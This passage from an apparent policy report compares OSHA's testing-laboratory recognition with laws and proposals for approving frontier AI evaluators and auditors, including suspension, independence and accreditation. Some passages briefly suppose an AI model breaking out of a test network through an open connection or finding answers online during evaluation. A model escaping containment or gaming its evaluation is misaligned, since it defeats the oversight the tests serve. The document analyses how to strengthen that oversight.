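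The assessors should also borrow OSHA's rule for faulty equipment. Suppose an evaluator confirmed on March 1 that its test network was sealed, then discovered an open connection on May 10. It would have to check every evaluation it had run on that network in those 70 days for outside connections, and report its findings to every developer involved.

The review could change test results as well as uncover more break-ins. A model with an open connection might have found a solution online and looked more capable than it was, or wasted its attempts on the wrong computers and looked less capable. Either way, the evaluator would have to repeat the test before anyone relied on the score.

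OSHA's revocation procedure would normally end once the evaluator had fixed the connection. This is reasonable for a missing record or an overdue calibration, where the correction usually solves the problem. But closing the connection doesn't undo a break-in at a real company. After a serious accident, an agency should be able to impose lasting conditions, such as requiring an outside check of the network before every hacking test for a year. A second accident with the same cause should count heavily against the evaluator, much as OSHA considers violations from the previous 24 months.

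### Suspending one type of test

If an evaluator's network is leaking, the agency should also be able to suspend its hacking tests the same day, without waiting out a 60-day notice. OSHA's procedure doesn't provide this power. The evaluator could continue with work that doesn't pose this danger, such as asking a model written questions about biology and having experts grade the answers.

A sudden suspension could ruin a small evaluator that had done nothing wrong, so the agency's power to suspend should have limits. The rules could require the agency to justify a suspension in writing within a week and lift it after 30 days unless it had formally proposed a revocation or a new condition. The evaluator could end the suspension sooner by showing independent assessors that the network was sealed. The agency should announce a suspension immediately, because developers might otherwise keep sending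 models to the suspended evaluator. OSHA did not announce its two revocations immediately.

An agency can suspend part of an evaluator's recognition only if it has recognized the evaluator for specific types of test. If it had recognized the evaluator simply as competent to test AI, it would have to suspend the whole recognition or leave it in place, and would probably leave it in place.

### When there is nobody to take over

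When OSHA revokes a laboratory's recognition, manufacturers can switch to another laboratory that tests against the same published standards. A manufacturer of power supplies, for example, can go to Intertek or UL, though it will pay for new tests and may lose some sales.

A developer would find it harder to replace its evaluator. A new evaluator would need to negotiate access to an unreleased model, set up secure computers and learn the developer's systems. It would also need its own tasks, because evaluators keep many of theirs secret so that models can't train on them. Results from the two evaluators might not be comparable, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

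Removing an evaluator would also create a capacity problem. Suppose an agency has recognized three evaluators for hacking tests, each can test four models a year, and developers release ten models a year. If the agency removes one evaluator, the other two can test only eight models, so two will either wait or go untested. Developers would complain about the delay, and the agency would come under pressure to restore the evaluator before it had fixed its problems. The evaluator would know this, which would make the threat of revocation less credible.

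Withdrawing an AI tester's recognition might not stop the people who made the mistake from testing AI systems. So few people know how to run these tests that a rival would probably hire the tester's staff within weeks. That could be good if the problem was bad management, but bad if the engineers were careless.

An agency could prepare to replace an evaluator before it needed to revoke anyone's recognition. It could require each evaluator to deposit its tasks, scoring rules and software with the agency, under tight security, so that a replacement could continue the work. It could also recognize at least two evaluators for each type of test and give each of them regular assignments, even if one was clearly better, so that none became indispensable. Government testers such as CAISI could fill a short gap, though they have their own work to do.

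Most importantly, if a law required an outside test before release, a developer that lost its evaluator should have to delay the release rather than skip the test. Otherwise, developers would have less reason to help a replacement get started, and might even benefit when their evaluator lost its recognition. The delay would be expensive, but developers could reduce the risk by helping to build up more than one good evaluator in advance.

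## How AI laws and proposals would approve testers

Under OSHA's program, employers must use approved equipment, and OSHA decides whose approval counts. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that makes AI developers hire outside auditors, and California passed two laws on who can work as an auditor. Neither state combined a duty to hire auditors with a process for approving them, but a bill in Congress would.

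Most of these laws concern audits, which differ from the tests described so far. An evaluator measures what a model can do, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor mostly checks whether a company has the safeguards it claims and follows its own rules, so a developer could pass an audit even if its model is dangerous. The same organization may do both kinds of work.

### Illinois requires audits

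The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) described it as the first US law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit the company's compliance with the act's main section. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model's help with a biological weapon.

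Suppose a developer's framework promises to test how much help each new model can give with a weapon before releasing it. An auditor who found no record of the test for one model would have to report the failure if it was material. But the developer also decides how much help is too much, and if it sets that threshold far too high, the auditor can still report that the company complied.

The Illinois act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The act doesn't name anyone to judge this, so the developer hiring the auditor does, whereas OSHA itself judges whether a laboratory is competent.

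Under the act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The hypothetical evaluator from the discussion of independence might meet these rules despite its three ties to one developer. The act allows the developer to pay the evaluator. The investment fund owns shares in both companies, but neither company owns part of the other. The evaluator's chief scientist owns her shares in the developer personally, so the act probably wouldn't bar the evaluator, though the audit report would have to disclose the shares if she worked on the audit.

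From 2027, privately held developers must also tell the state who owns 5 percent or more of them. That disclosure would include the fund's 8 percent stake, but the audit rules don't require anyone to compare it with a list of the auditor's owners.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. This protects trade secrets but could leave few records for the auditor or anyone who later wants to check its work. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report, and must send that version to the state.

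The audit rules don't provide for inspecting auditors or disqualifying bad ones. If an auditor approved a developer that had skipped half its tests, the developer could hire the same auditor again the next year.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as the third state law built on the same template, after California's and New York's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), also requires developers to publish a safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) identified Illinois's audit requirement as the main difference between its law and the other two. New York therefore requires no outside audit and has no auditors to approve.

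### California approves auditors

California legislators tried to require AI audits before the state had a system for approving auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a July hearing, lists four bills from 2025 whose earlier versions would have required outside audits. One became the state's frontier AI act, without the audit requirement. Trade associations had complained that the auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no rules for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who could audit and by what standards. On September 9, 2026, the governor signed two laws that begin to create such a system.

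The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. This probably includes a review of whether a developer followed its published safety framework, because California's frontier AI act requires the developer to publish and follow one, but probably not a test of a model's hacking ability by itself.

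Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor submits its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, its standard operating procedure, and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The law doesn't require the agency to inspect the auditor or test its staff. A registered auditor must assign a team with the necessary skills, but it judges those skills itself.

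The independence rules are more specific than Illinois's. An auditor can't accept an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, though it may charge a reasonable fee. It can't audit a system it helped design or operate, so Goodfire couldn't audit the training methods it is helping OpenAI improve. It also can't assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

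Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with developers. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer right after giving it a favorable report.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate. The agency can remove the auditor from the registry after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency instead reports violations to the California Board of Accountancy, which knows about conflicts of interest but presumably has little experience with testing AI models.

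The registry could be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version, while OSHA spent about $870,000 on its program in fiscal year 2012. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower estimate, each would pay $100,000 a year. The law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of the registry but doesn't require it to recover the full cost.

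SB 813, the second law, is closer to OSHA's kind of recognition. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the same agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations." An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether the applicant has enough technical experts and whether its operations or management depend on the company it assesses. METR relies on developers for access to unreleased models, and the agency will have to decide whether that reliance counts as operational dependence.

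An earlier version of SB 813, which the Assembly committee analyzed, would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to do this for health care, finance, transportation and all other fields. The final law has no commission. The agency will consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and applicants will propose their own methods. This resembles recognition for a method, which suits a field with few test standards, but only if the agency can tell a good method from a bad one.

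The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has to consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, failure to follow standards, conduct that casts doubt on the organization's integrity or competence, and "lapses in cybersecurity." The cybersecurity ground would be useful if an AI system escapes from a test network. The procedures could also allow immediate suspension, which OSHA's revocation procedure doesn't. A designated organization must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require inspections, so the agency could easily rely on what the organization chose to tell it.

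SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one of these organizations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. The main incentive is that if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A developer worried about lawsuits might pay for an audit, but one whose model would do badly could skip it.

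### Europe approves testers for other kinds of AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require outside evaluators. Developers who sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models for large-scale dangers, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

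The code expects evaluators to know the danger they are testing for, to have experience with model evaluations, and to protect confidential information. The developer decides whether a candidate qualifies, which makes the second exception easy to abuse. An official list of approved evaluators would make abuse harder, because a developer could hardly claim that nobody was suitable if ten listed organizations had offered to do the work.

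The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These experts work for the Commission on a particular case, so appointing them is more like OSHA hiring a contractor than recognizing a laboratory.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems closely resemble OSHA's program, although the main duties for those systems have not yet taken effect. National authorities designate private organizations, called notified bodies, to assess certain systems before sale, including some that identify people by their faces. A notified body must show that it is competent and independent of the companies it assesses. The authority monitors it and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. But these rules cover particular uses of AI, and a developer doesn't need a notified body's approval to release a general-purpose frontier model.

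### What Washington has agreed to and what it is considering

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so the accord covers most of the leading American developers. But it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it would give the government no legal power to object if a company hired its own business partner as the auditor.

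The *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, which U.S. Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito reintroduced in 2025, would give NIST a year to write voluntary guidelines for testing AI. A committee of up to 20 experts would then study how other fields license, certify or accredit their inspectors, and recommend qualifications for AI testers. The recommendations would not be binding and could arrive more than two years after the bill became law.

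The bill's definition requires an outside tester to show "financial independence" from the developer and to share no employees with it. An evaluator that earned 40 percent of its revenue from one developer would have trouble meeting this definition but could probably satisfy Illinois's rule.

The bill would also have the Commerce Department study whether laboratories in NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program could test AI systems. Neither this bill nor California's two new laws name UL or OSHA's program as a model.

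The House has a much more ambitious bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

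According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), an Under Secretary would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", a term California also uses. The largest developers would have to hire one. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, writes that the verifier would assess whether the developer's safety framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. This is a much better test than the one in Illinois, which a developer can pass by following a weak framework.

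The bill grew out of a June discussion draft that the California committee also described. Under the draft, CAISI would have set qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, received their results, and suspended or revoked the licenses of those that broke the rules. It would also have published periodic summaries of what the audits found, a practice OSHA could usefully copy. The draft applied to every large developer, but the bill as introduced requires verification only for "very large" ones.

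Rep. Lori Trahan's office argued in a document about the draft that private verifiers would be more agile than a federal regulator. They probably would be, but OSHA's experience shows that a slow agency can hold up a fast laboratory. A verifier's agility would be of little use if licensing it took as long as OSHA took to recognize JET.

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers, letting them improve their methods, and allowing a verifier's license to be revoked if its methods fail in practice. The power to revoke licenses is necessary, but an agency that waits for such failures may learn about a poor verifier from a successful attack, and blind tests could reveal the problem earlier.

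Competition among verifiers is also riskier than competition among OSHA-recognized laboratories, which all apply the same published standards. Two licensed verifiers could disagree about whether a framework is "adequate," and a developer would prefer the one that was easier to satisfy. The licensing agency would need to compare verifiers' decisions and question any verifier that never found a framework inadequate.

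According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would also override state laws that impose new obligations on developers in areas including auditing. This would probably end Illinois's audits. The effect on California's registry is less clear, because its rules apply to auditors.

### A private system with a public supervisor

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, is the main non-government proposal. It would have auditors check a developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practices. An audit would cover the whole company, including its computer security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. This would be like inspecting a power supply manufacturer's management and security as well as its product.

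Because audits vary in depth, they propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information and a wider view of the company's risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
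- **AAL-3** would have the auditor take still less on trust. They don't consider it feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

Readers could use a level to judge how much to rely on a favorable report. METR's six people at Anthropic and a reviewer who only reads a published document might both find no serious problems, but METR's finding would deserve more confidence. OSHA doesn't need levels like these, because the test standard already specifies how thoroughly a laboratory must test a power supply.

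Brundage and colleagues propose approving auditors through a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program, with tiered certifications, specialty endorsements and ways to hold auditors accountable. The specialty endorsements would work much like OSHA's scope of recognition. If no single organization had all the necessary expertise, several could work together or subcontract parts of an audit.

They would leave setting up the program to the organizations that evaluate AI. A separate nonprofit would supervise the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The government would have final approval over the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could punish bad auditors, including by revoking their accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published research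 on the number and quality of audits, the kind of information missing from OSHA's short list of revocations.

The design resembles the two-layer plan that OSHA dropped in 1988 as cumbersome, which put private accreditation bodies under the agency. An AI program with this design would also be cumbersome, and it would create a conflict of interest because existing evaluators could set entry requirements that suited themselves. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, any of which might want accreditation. These contributors are also among the few people who know what a good audit requires, so leaving them out would be worse. The supervisor should have the final say on entry requirements as well as on punishments.

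The paper comes closest to OSHA's program in a comparison about secrecy, which lists "consumer product testing laboratories" among the outsiders with whom companies already share sensitive information. But its model for supervising auditors comes from accounting.

Anthropic proposed a looser framework in June 2026, which the California committee quoted. It would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their latest risk report. The evaluator could say whether it disagreed with the report's conclusions. The framework recommends "exploring" a licensing system for evaluators. Until one existed, developers would presumably choose evaluators much as they do now.

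### Which scheme is closest to OSHA's

The table compares the schemes with OSHA's program. "None" means that the scheme sets no such rule for outside testers.

| Scheme and status | Who must be tested | Who approves the tester | Competence and independence | Who checks the tester | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's NRTL program (law) | Makers of certain workplace equipment, in effect | OSHA | Capability for each test standard; no uncontrolled ties | OSHA, at least every two years | Revocation or refused renewal |
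| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | None | Experience with safety experts; no financial interest | None | None |
| California AB 1405 (law, registry by 2029) | Nobody | State agency, by registration | Skilled team; no impairing ties | State agency, after complaints | Removal from the registry |
| California SB 813 (law, voluntary for developers) | Nobody | State agency, by designation | Technical experts; no dependence on the developer | State agency, through yearly reports | Suspension or termination |
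| New York RAISE Act (law) | Nobody | None | None | None | None |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories' most capable models, with exceptions | The developer | Relevant expertise and security; independence | None | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | No one with legal power | None enforceable | None enforceable | None enforceable |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large frontier developers | Federal Under Secretary, by license | Federal licensing rules | Federal Under Secretary | Revocation |
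| VET AI Act (bill) | Nobody | None | Technical expertise; financial independence | None | None |
| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | Frontier developers | Private accreditation program | Tiers and specialties; cooling-off periods | Nonprofit supervisor | Loss of accreditation |

The FRONTIER Act is more like OSHA's program than the other frontier AI laws and proposals are, because it would require outside verification and have the government decide who may do it. The bill may never pass, and it lacks detailed test standards. King considers the lack of standards a strength because the methods can change with the models, but it also means that a license would give less information than an NRTL's scope does about how a verifier reaches its conclusions.

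Among the laws already enacted, SB 813 has the approval process most similar to OSHA's. Its biggest gap is that it doesn't require anyone to use an approved organization. Illinois could easily fix the biggest gap in its own law, the lack of an approval process, by accepting only auditors that California has designated, once California has published its criteria and designated enough of them. There is precedent for relying on another government's judgment of testers, since states that run their own workplace safety programs already accept certifications from the laboratories OSHA recognizes. But an Illinois legislator might reasonably want to see how strict California is first.

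### Developers carry the duty

All the schemes that call for outside testing place the responsibility on the developer, whereas OSHA's rules place it on the employer who uses the equipment. None of the schemes gives a hospital that buys a frontier model a similar duty, even if the developer has skipped a required audit.

Putting the duty on developers makes sense for AI. There are a handful of frontier developers and millions of users, so a regulator could check the developers much more easily. A duty on users would do nothing about dangers inside a developer before it releases a model, which Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act both address to some extent. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

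OSHA's approach gives buyers a reason to care who did the testing, but the developer-only schemes mostly don't. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could create that reason by including audits in their purchasing requirements, especially for uses in health and defense. A public hospital could then refuse a model whose developer had no audit from an accredited auditor. Governments could do this without regulating private buyers, but a developer that didn't need government customers could ignore the requirement.

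## Government recognition compared with accreditation

OSHA decides for itself which laboratories are competent, although accreditation bodies already make a similar judgment about thousands of laboratories. Other federal agencies rely more on accreditation. A government that wanted reliable tests of frontier models could follow either example, use the developers' own tests, or do the testing itself.

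### Four ways to trust a test

| Basis for trust | Power supply | Frontier model | The government's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's declaration | The manufacturer tests it and states that it meets the standard | The developer publishes its own results | Check products already on sale and punish false statements |
| Accreditation | An accredited laboratory tests it | An accredited evaluator tests it | Decide which accreditation counts |
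| Recognition | An NRTL tests and certifies it | An evaluator that an agency has approved for that type of test does the work | Assess and supervise the testers |
| Government testing | Government engineers test it | CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute tests it | Hire the testers and equip them |

Government recognition, accreditation and manufacturers' self-declaration overlap. An NRTL may use a manufacturer's test data, and OSHA's manual relies on the ISO standards that accreditation bodies use. The three differ mainly in who vouches for the tester's competence. When a manufacturer declares its own product safe, nobody outside the company does, unless an inspector happens to check that product once it is on sale.

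### What an accreditation body does

Three of the best-known American accreditation bodies are A2LA, ANAB and NVLAP. A2LA is an independent nonprofit. ANAB belongs to the standards coordinator ANSI. NVLAP is a government program, part of the same institute as CAISI, but laboratories join it voluntarily.

All three work in much the same way. A laboratory applies for a scope, which lists the tests it wants the accreditation to cover. Assessors with experience in those tests read its procedures, visit to watch its staff at work, and report any failures to meet ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory corrects them, the accreditation body decides whether to accredit it, and assessors return at intervals to check that it still meets the standard. The laboratory pays for all of this, even at NVLAP.

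Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international arrangements, long run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). A regulator can therefore accept a laboratory accredited by a body in another country without sending its own staff abroad.

Accreditation is in one respect better suited to AI than OSHA's program is. OSHA recognizes laboratories only for published test standards, while ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use a method it developed itself if it shows that the method works. An evaluator could therefore seek accreditation for its own hacking test, though the assessors would still need to know enough about frontier models to judge the evidence that the test works.

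The fees that laboratories pay accreditation bodies create a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that finds one body too strict can try another. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on a similar problem among auditors, including a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when paid from a common pool than when paid by the firms they audited. OSHA also charges its laboratories, but they can't get NRTL recognition from anyone else.

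### What accreditation cannot do

An accreditation body assesses laboratories against a standard that others wrote for every kind of laboratory. It has no power to make a law barring a manufacturer from owning the laboratory that tests its products. OSHA can set such criteria by regulation, and it did so when it required laboratories to have "complete" independence.

An accreditation body can also impose requirements on a laboratory, but only through its contract with the laboratory. If the laboratory refuses, the body can only withdraw the accreditation. The laboratory may then lose customers, but its reports remain lawful unless an agency's rules depend on accreditation. By contrast, when OSHA made Curtis-Straus pay for an outside monitor, the laboratory had to agree or lose the power to approve equipment for American workplaces.

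A government agency can have stronger powers to get information from laboratories than an accreditation body has. An accreditation body sees what the laboratory shows it and generally keeps its assessment reports confidential. OSHA gets most of its information about laboratories in a similar way, by making access a condition of recognition. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, can legally compel laboratories in the United States to answer its questions, and a laboratory that sends it false test results may be breaking federal rules.

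Finally, accreditation alone doesn't determine whether anyone has obeyed the law. A factory owner who buys a power supply without an NRTL mark can still be cited, even if the manufacturer has an excellent accredited laboratory. An agency can give accreditation legal force by writing it into a rule, but remains responsible for that choice.

### Why OSHA refused suppliers' declarations

OSHA has had to defend its program against the much simpler alternative of accepting manufacturers' own declarations of conformity. An industry trade association proposed this for information technology products. OSHA asked for evidence in 2005, found the answers unconvincing and dropped the idea in April 2007. Three months later the European Commission requested the same change for electrical products in general, then later limited its request to low-risk ones.

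The European Commission wanted OSHA to accept a supplier's declaration of conformity, which is the manufacturer's own statement that a product meets the safety requirements. The European Union already used this system for most ordinary electrical equipment. Manufacturers there had to keep a file showing that the product complied but did not have to hire an outside laboratory. National authorities inspected products after they went on sale and could ban or recall dangerous ones.

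The request came through a council that the United States and the EU had set up to remove trade barriers. In May 2008 the Secretary of Labor told the council that OSHA would reconsider the matter. OSHA then asked the public 45 questions in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2008) and received 74 comments. It refused the request in a notice of the same name (2010).

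By law, OSHA could change its rule only if substantial evidence showed that the new system would give workers "a high degree of protection," and it did not find that evidence. In 2005, about 0.46 of every 100,000 American private-sector workers missed at least three days of work because of an electrical injury involving equipment. The nearest European figure was 0.87. OSHA admitted that the two sets of data used different definitions and did not measure injuries from products that failed to meet standards.

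It put more weight on two European studies of products on sale. In the first, 72 percent of 226 portable lamps failed at least one technical requirement, and 74 lamps had serious hazards. In the second, authorities tested 210 extension cord sets and judged about 58 percent unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or recall. The Commission and others replied that the authorities had chosen types of products with known problems rather than picking at random.

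OSHA said this objection missed the point, because the studies showed that the European system let many dangerous products reach buyers. The studies did show that, but OSHA had no matching sample of lamps with an NRTL's mark, so they could not show how much better its own program was. OSHA was also comparing Europe's system as it worked in practice with its own as it was supposed to work. It said its staff audited every laboratory each year, but GAO found in 2012 that many of those audits weren't happening.

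On the American side, UL reported that 16 percent of information technology equipment and 45 percent of lighting failed to meet the standard when it first tested them. The Commission had a good answer to this kind of evidence, which was that manufacturers who rely on declarations also test prototypes and fix them, so a failure in UL's laboratory does not mean the product would have gone on sale with the fault. Neither side had data on how many faults manufacturers would catch on their own.

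The practical reasons for refusing were stronger. A system of declarations depends on a government that can catch and remove bad products, and OSHA had no authority to recall, ban or confiscate them. OSHA estimated that running the system could cost about $360 million a year, nearly two-thirds of its entire $558 million budget, while the NRTL program's budget was about $1 million. This comparison covers only government spending and leaves out the fees that manufacturers pay to laboratories. OSHA's estimate was also for a much more thorough system than Europe's, since most EU countries had fewer than ten inspectors for these rules.

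OSHA also rejected several compromises. One would have let laboratories accredited under ILAC's scheme do the testing, without the factory inspections that NRTLs carry out. OSHA said it would first have to establish that those laboratories were as effective as the ones it recognized. Another commenter proposed that OSHA recognize manufacturers' own laboratories for testing while NRTLs continued to handle certification. OSHA saw some merit in this but doubted it could find the staff.

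### Whether the reasons apply to AI

Some commenters pointed out that American carmakers certify their own cars. OSHA answered that a few large, well-known companies dominated that industry and that recalls cost them a great deal, while makers of electrical products could be small, foreign and hard to trace. Frontier developers look more like carmakers in that they are few and well known.

Recalls are the weak part of the comparison. Replacing a model on the developer's own servers costs far less than repairing a million cars, so the threat of a recall deters AI developers less than carmakers. A developer also can't recall a model whose weights it has published. The Department of Justice can ask a court to stop the sale of defective cars, a power that most AI laws don't give anyone.

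OSHA's comparison with protective equipment is also useful. An inspector can usually tell by looking whether gloves are suitable, but not whether the insulation inside a power supply is sound. Similarly, a hospital can't tell by looking at an AI model whether it would help someone make a weapon. Developers' declarations are worth having, but they are a poor substitute for outside tests of the most serious dangers.

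### Toys and the laboratories that manufacturers own

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) combines accreditation with a government decision. Under the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, a company that makes or imports a children's product must have samples tested by a laboratory that CPSC has accepted. To be accepted, a laboratory needs ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation covering the relevant tests. CPSC checks the accreditation but doesn't repeat the accreditation body's assessment.

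According to the survey of audit systems by Raji and colleagues, the testing of children's products is mandatory and recurring, and the company chooses and pays the laboratory. The company then issues the certificate itself, based on the laboratory's results. The information technology industry had offered OSHA a similar compromise, in which an outside laboratory would test a product and the manufacturer would certify it.

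The act allows a manufacturer to own the laboratory. CPSC calls such a laboratory "firewalled" and must first find that using it would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent laboratory. The laboratory needs procedures that shield its results from the manufacturer's influence. It must tell CPSC immediately if anyone tries to hide or influence a result, and its staff must be able to report such attempts to CPSC in confidence.

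OSHA was less flexible than CPSC about Emerson's ownership of Electro-Test. CPSC's approach is easier to defend for toys than it would have been for Emerson's products, because a test for lead in paint gives a number that another laboratory can check cheaply.

An AI agency could treat a developer's internal testing team as a firewalled laboratory for simple, repeatable tests. It shouldn't do so for tests that depend on how hard the staff try, because a manager could weaken such a test without asking anyone to change a result. The confidential channel would be valuable in either case. Former OpenAI employees believe the company fired them over their contact with outside evaluators, and a legal right to report to an agency might have given them some protection.

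Accreditation hasn't kept bad laboratories out of CPSC's system, as the falsified test results from China showed. CPSC could withdraw its acceptance of the laboratories involved because it had kept the final decision for itself.

### Radios and the limits of accreditation

If the manufacturer adds a radio to our power supply so that engineers can monitor it from a control room, the product may need FCC certification as well as an NRTL's mark. A laboratory measures the product's radio emissions, and a separate private organization, called a telecommunications certification body, reviews the results and decides whether to certify the product.

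The FCC relies almost entirely on accreditation to judge whether a laboratory is competent. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), its rules deem a laboratory competent if it is accredited for the type of equipment it tests. The laboratory must be reassessed at least every two years. Four accreditation bodies can accredit laboratories in the United States for this purpose, and 24 others work in countries that have mutual recognition agreements with the United States.

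When the FCC set up the private certifiers in 1998, it expected to spend less time on applications and more on enforcement. But products with new and evolving technologies still need guidance from FCC staff before a certifier can approve them, which can take several months.

In May 2025 the FCC decided that accreditation did not adequately address who owns or controls a laboratory. Laboratories often see confidential details of a product months before it goes on sale, and most of the devices the FCC certifies are tested in China. The new rules bar a laboratory, certifier or accreditation body from the FCC's certification program if a "prohibited entity" owns 10 percent or more of it or otherwise controls it. Prohibited entities include companies on several national security lists and governments that the Commerce Department has designated foreign adversaries. Everyone in the program must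 also report owners with stakes of 5 percent or more.

In a news release about the FCC's first actions under the rules, Chairman Brendan Carr said, "Foreign adversary governments should not own and control the labs." By June 2026 the agency had refused or withdrawn recognition for 23 laboratories.

The FCC applies the limit strictly, as a case from Shenzhen shows. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that SGS, a Swiss testing company, owned 85 percent of the laboratory through a subsidiary, and a Chinese state company owned the other 15 percent. The laboratory argued that SGS's subsidiary chose the laboratory's general manager and seven of its ten directors. The FCC answered that 15 percent was over the limit and withdrew recognition on November 13, about six months after it first notified the laboratory.

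OSHA took almost ten years to decide whether Curtis-Straus could keep its recognition. The FCC was much faster because it applied a 10 percent ownership limit and did not have to work out who really controlled the laboratory. As a result, it may have removed a competent laboratory whose minority owner had little influence. The limit also does not address the conflict that worried OSHA, since a manufacturer that isn't on one of the government's lists can own far more than 10 percent of a laboratory.

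In another case, SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, admitted submitting numerous reports with data copied from other reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moves to Strip Chinese Lab of Telecom Equipment Vetting Power* (2026). FCC staff found 33 product registrations that apparently relied on identical test reports for entirely different products. The FCC recognizes only accredited laboratories, and a private certifier should have reviewed each application, so two layers of checking failed to stop the copying. This one case doesn't establish how common the problem is. But accreditation visits are occasional and mostly check whether a laboratory is competent, and a dishonest laboratory may well be competent.

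### From bad laboratories to whole countries

In April 2026, the FCC adopted a second order of the same name (2026), which focused less on individual laboratories. It created a faster queue for products with new technologies if they had been tested by a laboratory in the United States or a country with a reciprocal agreement. It also required laboratories and certifiers to disclose how many employees work on FCC testing and where. The FCC reasoned that a government can put pressure on people within its territory even if it owns no part of their employer.

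At about the same time, the FCC proposed in a fact sheet to stop recognizing any laboratory in a country without such an agreement. It voted for the ban on October 29. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, the prohibitions take effect in December 2028, and laboratories in China tested 82 percent of electronics in 2025.

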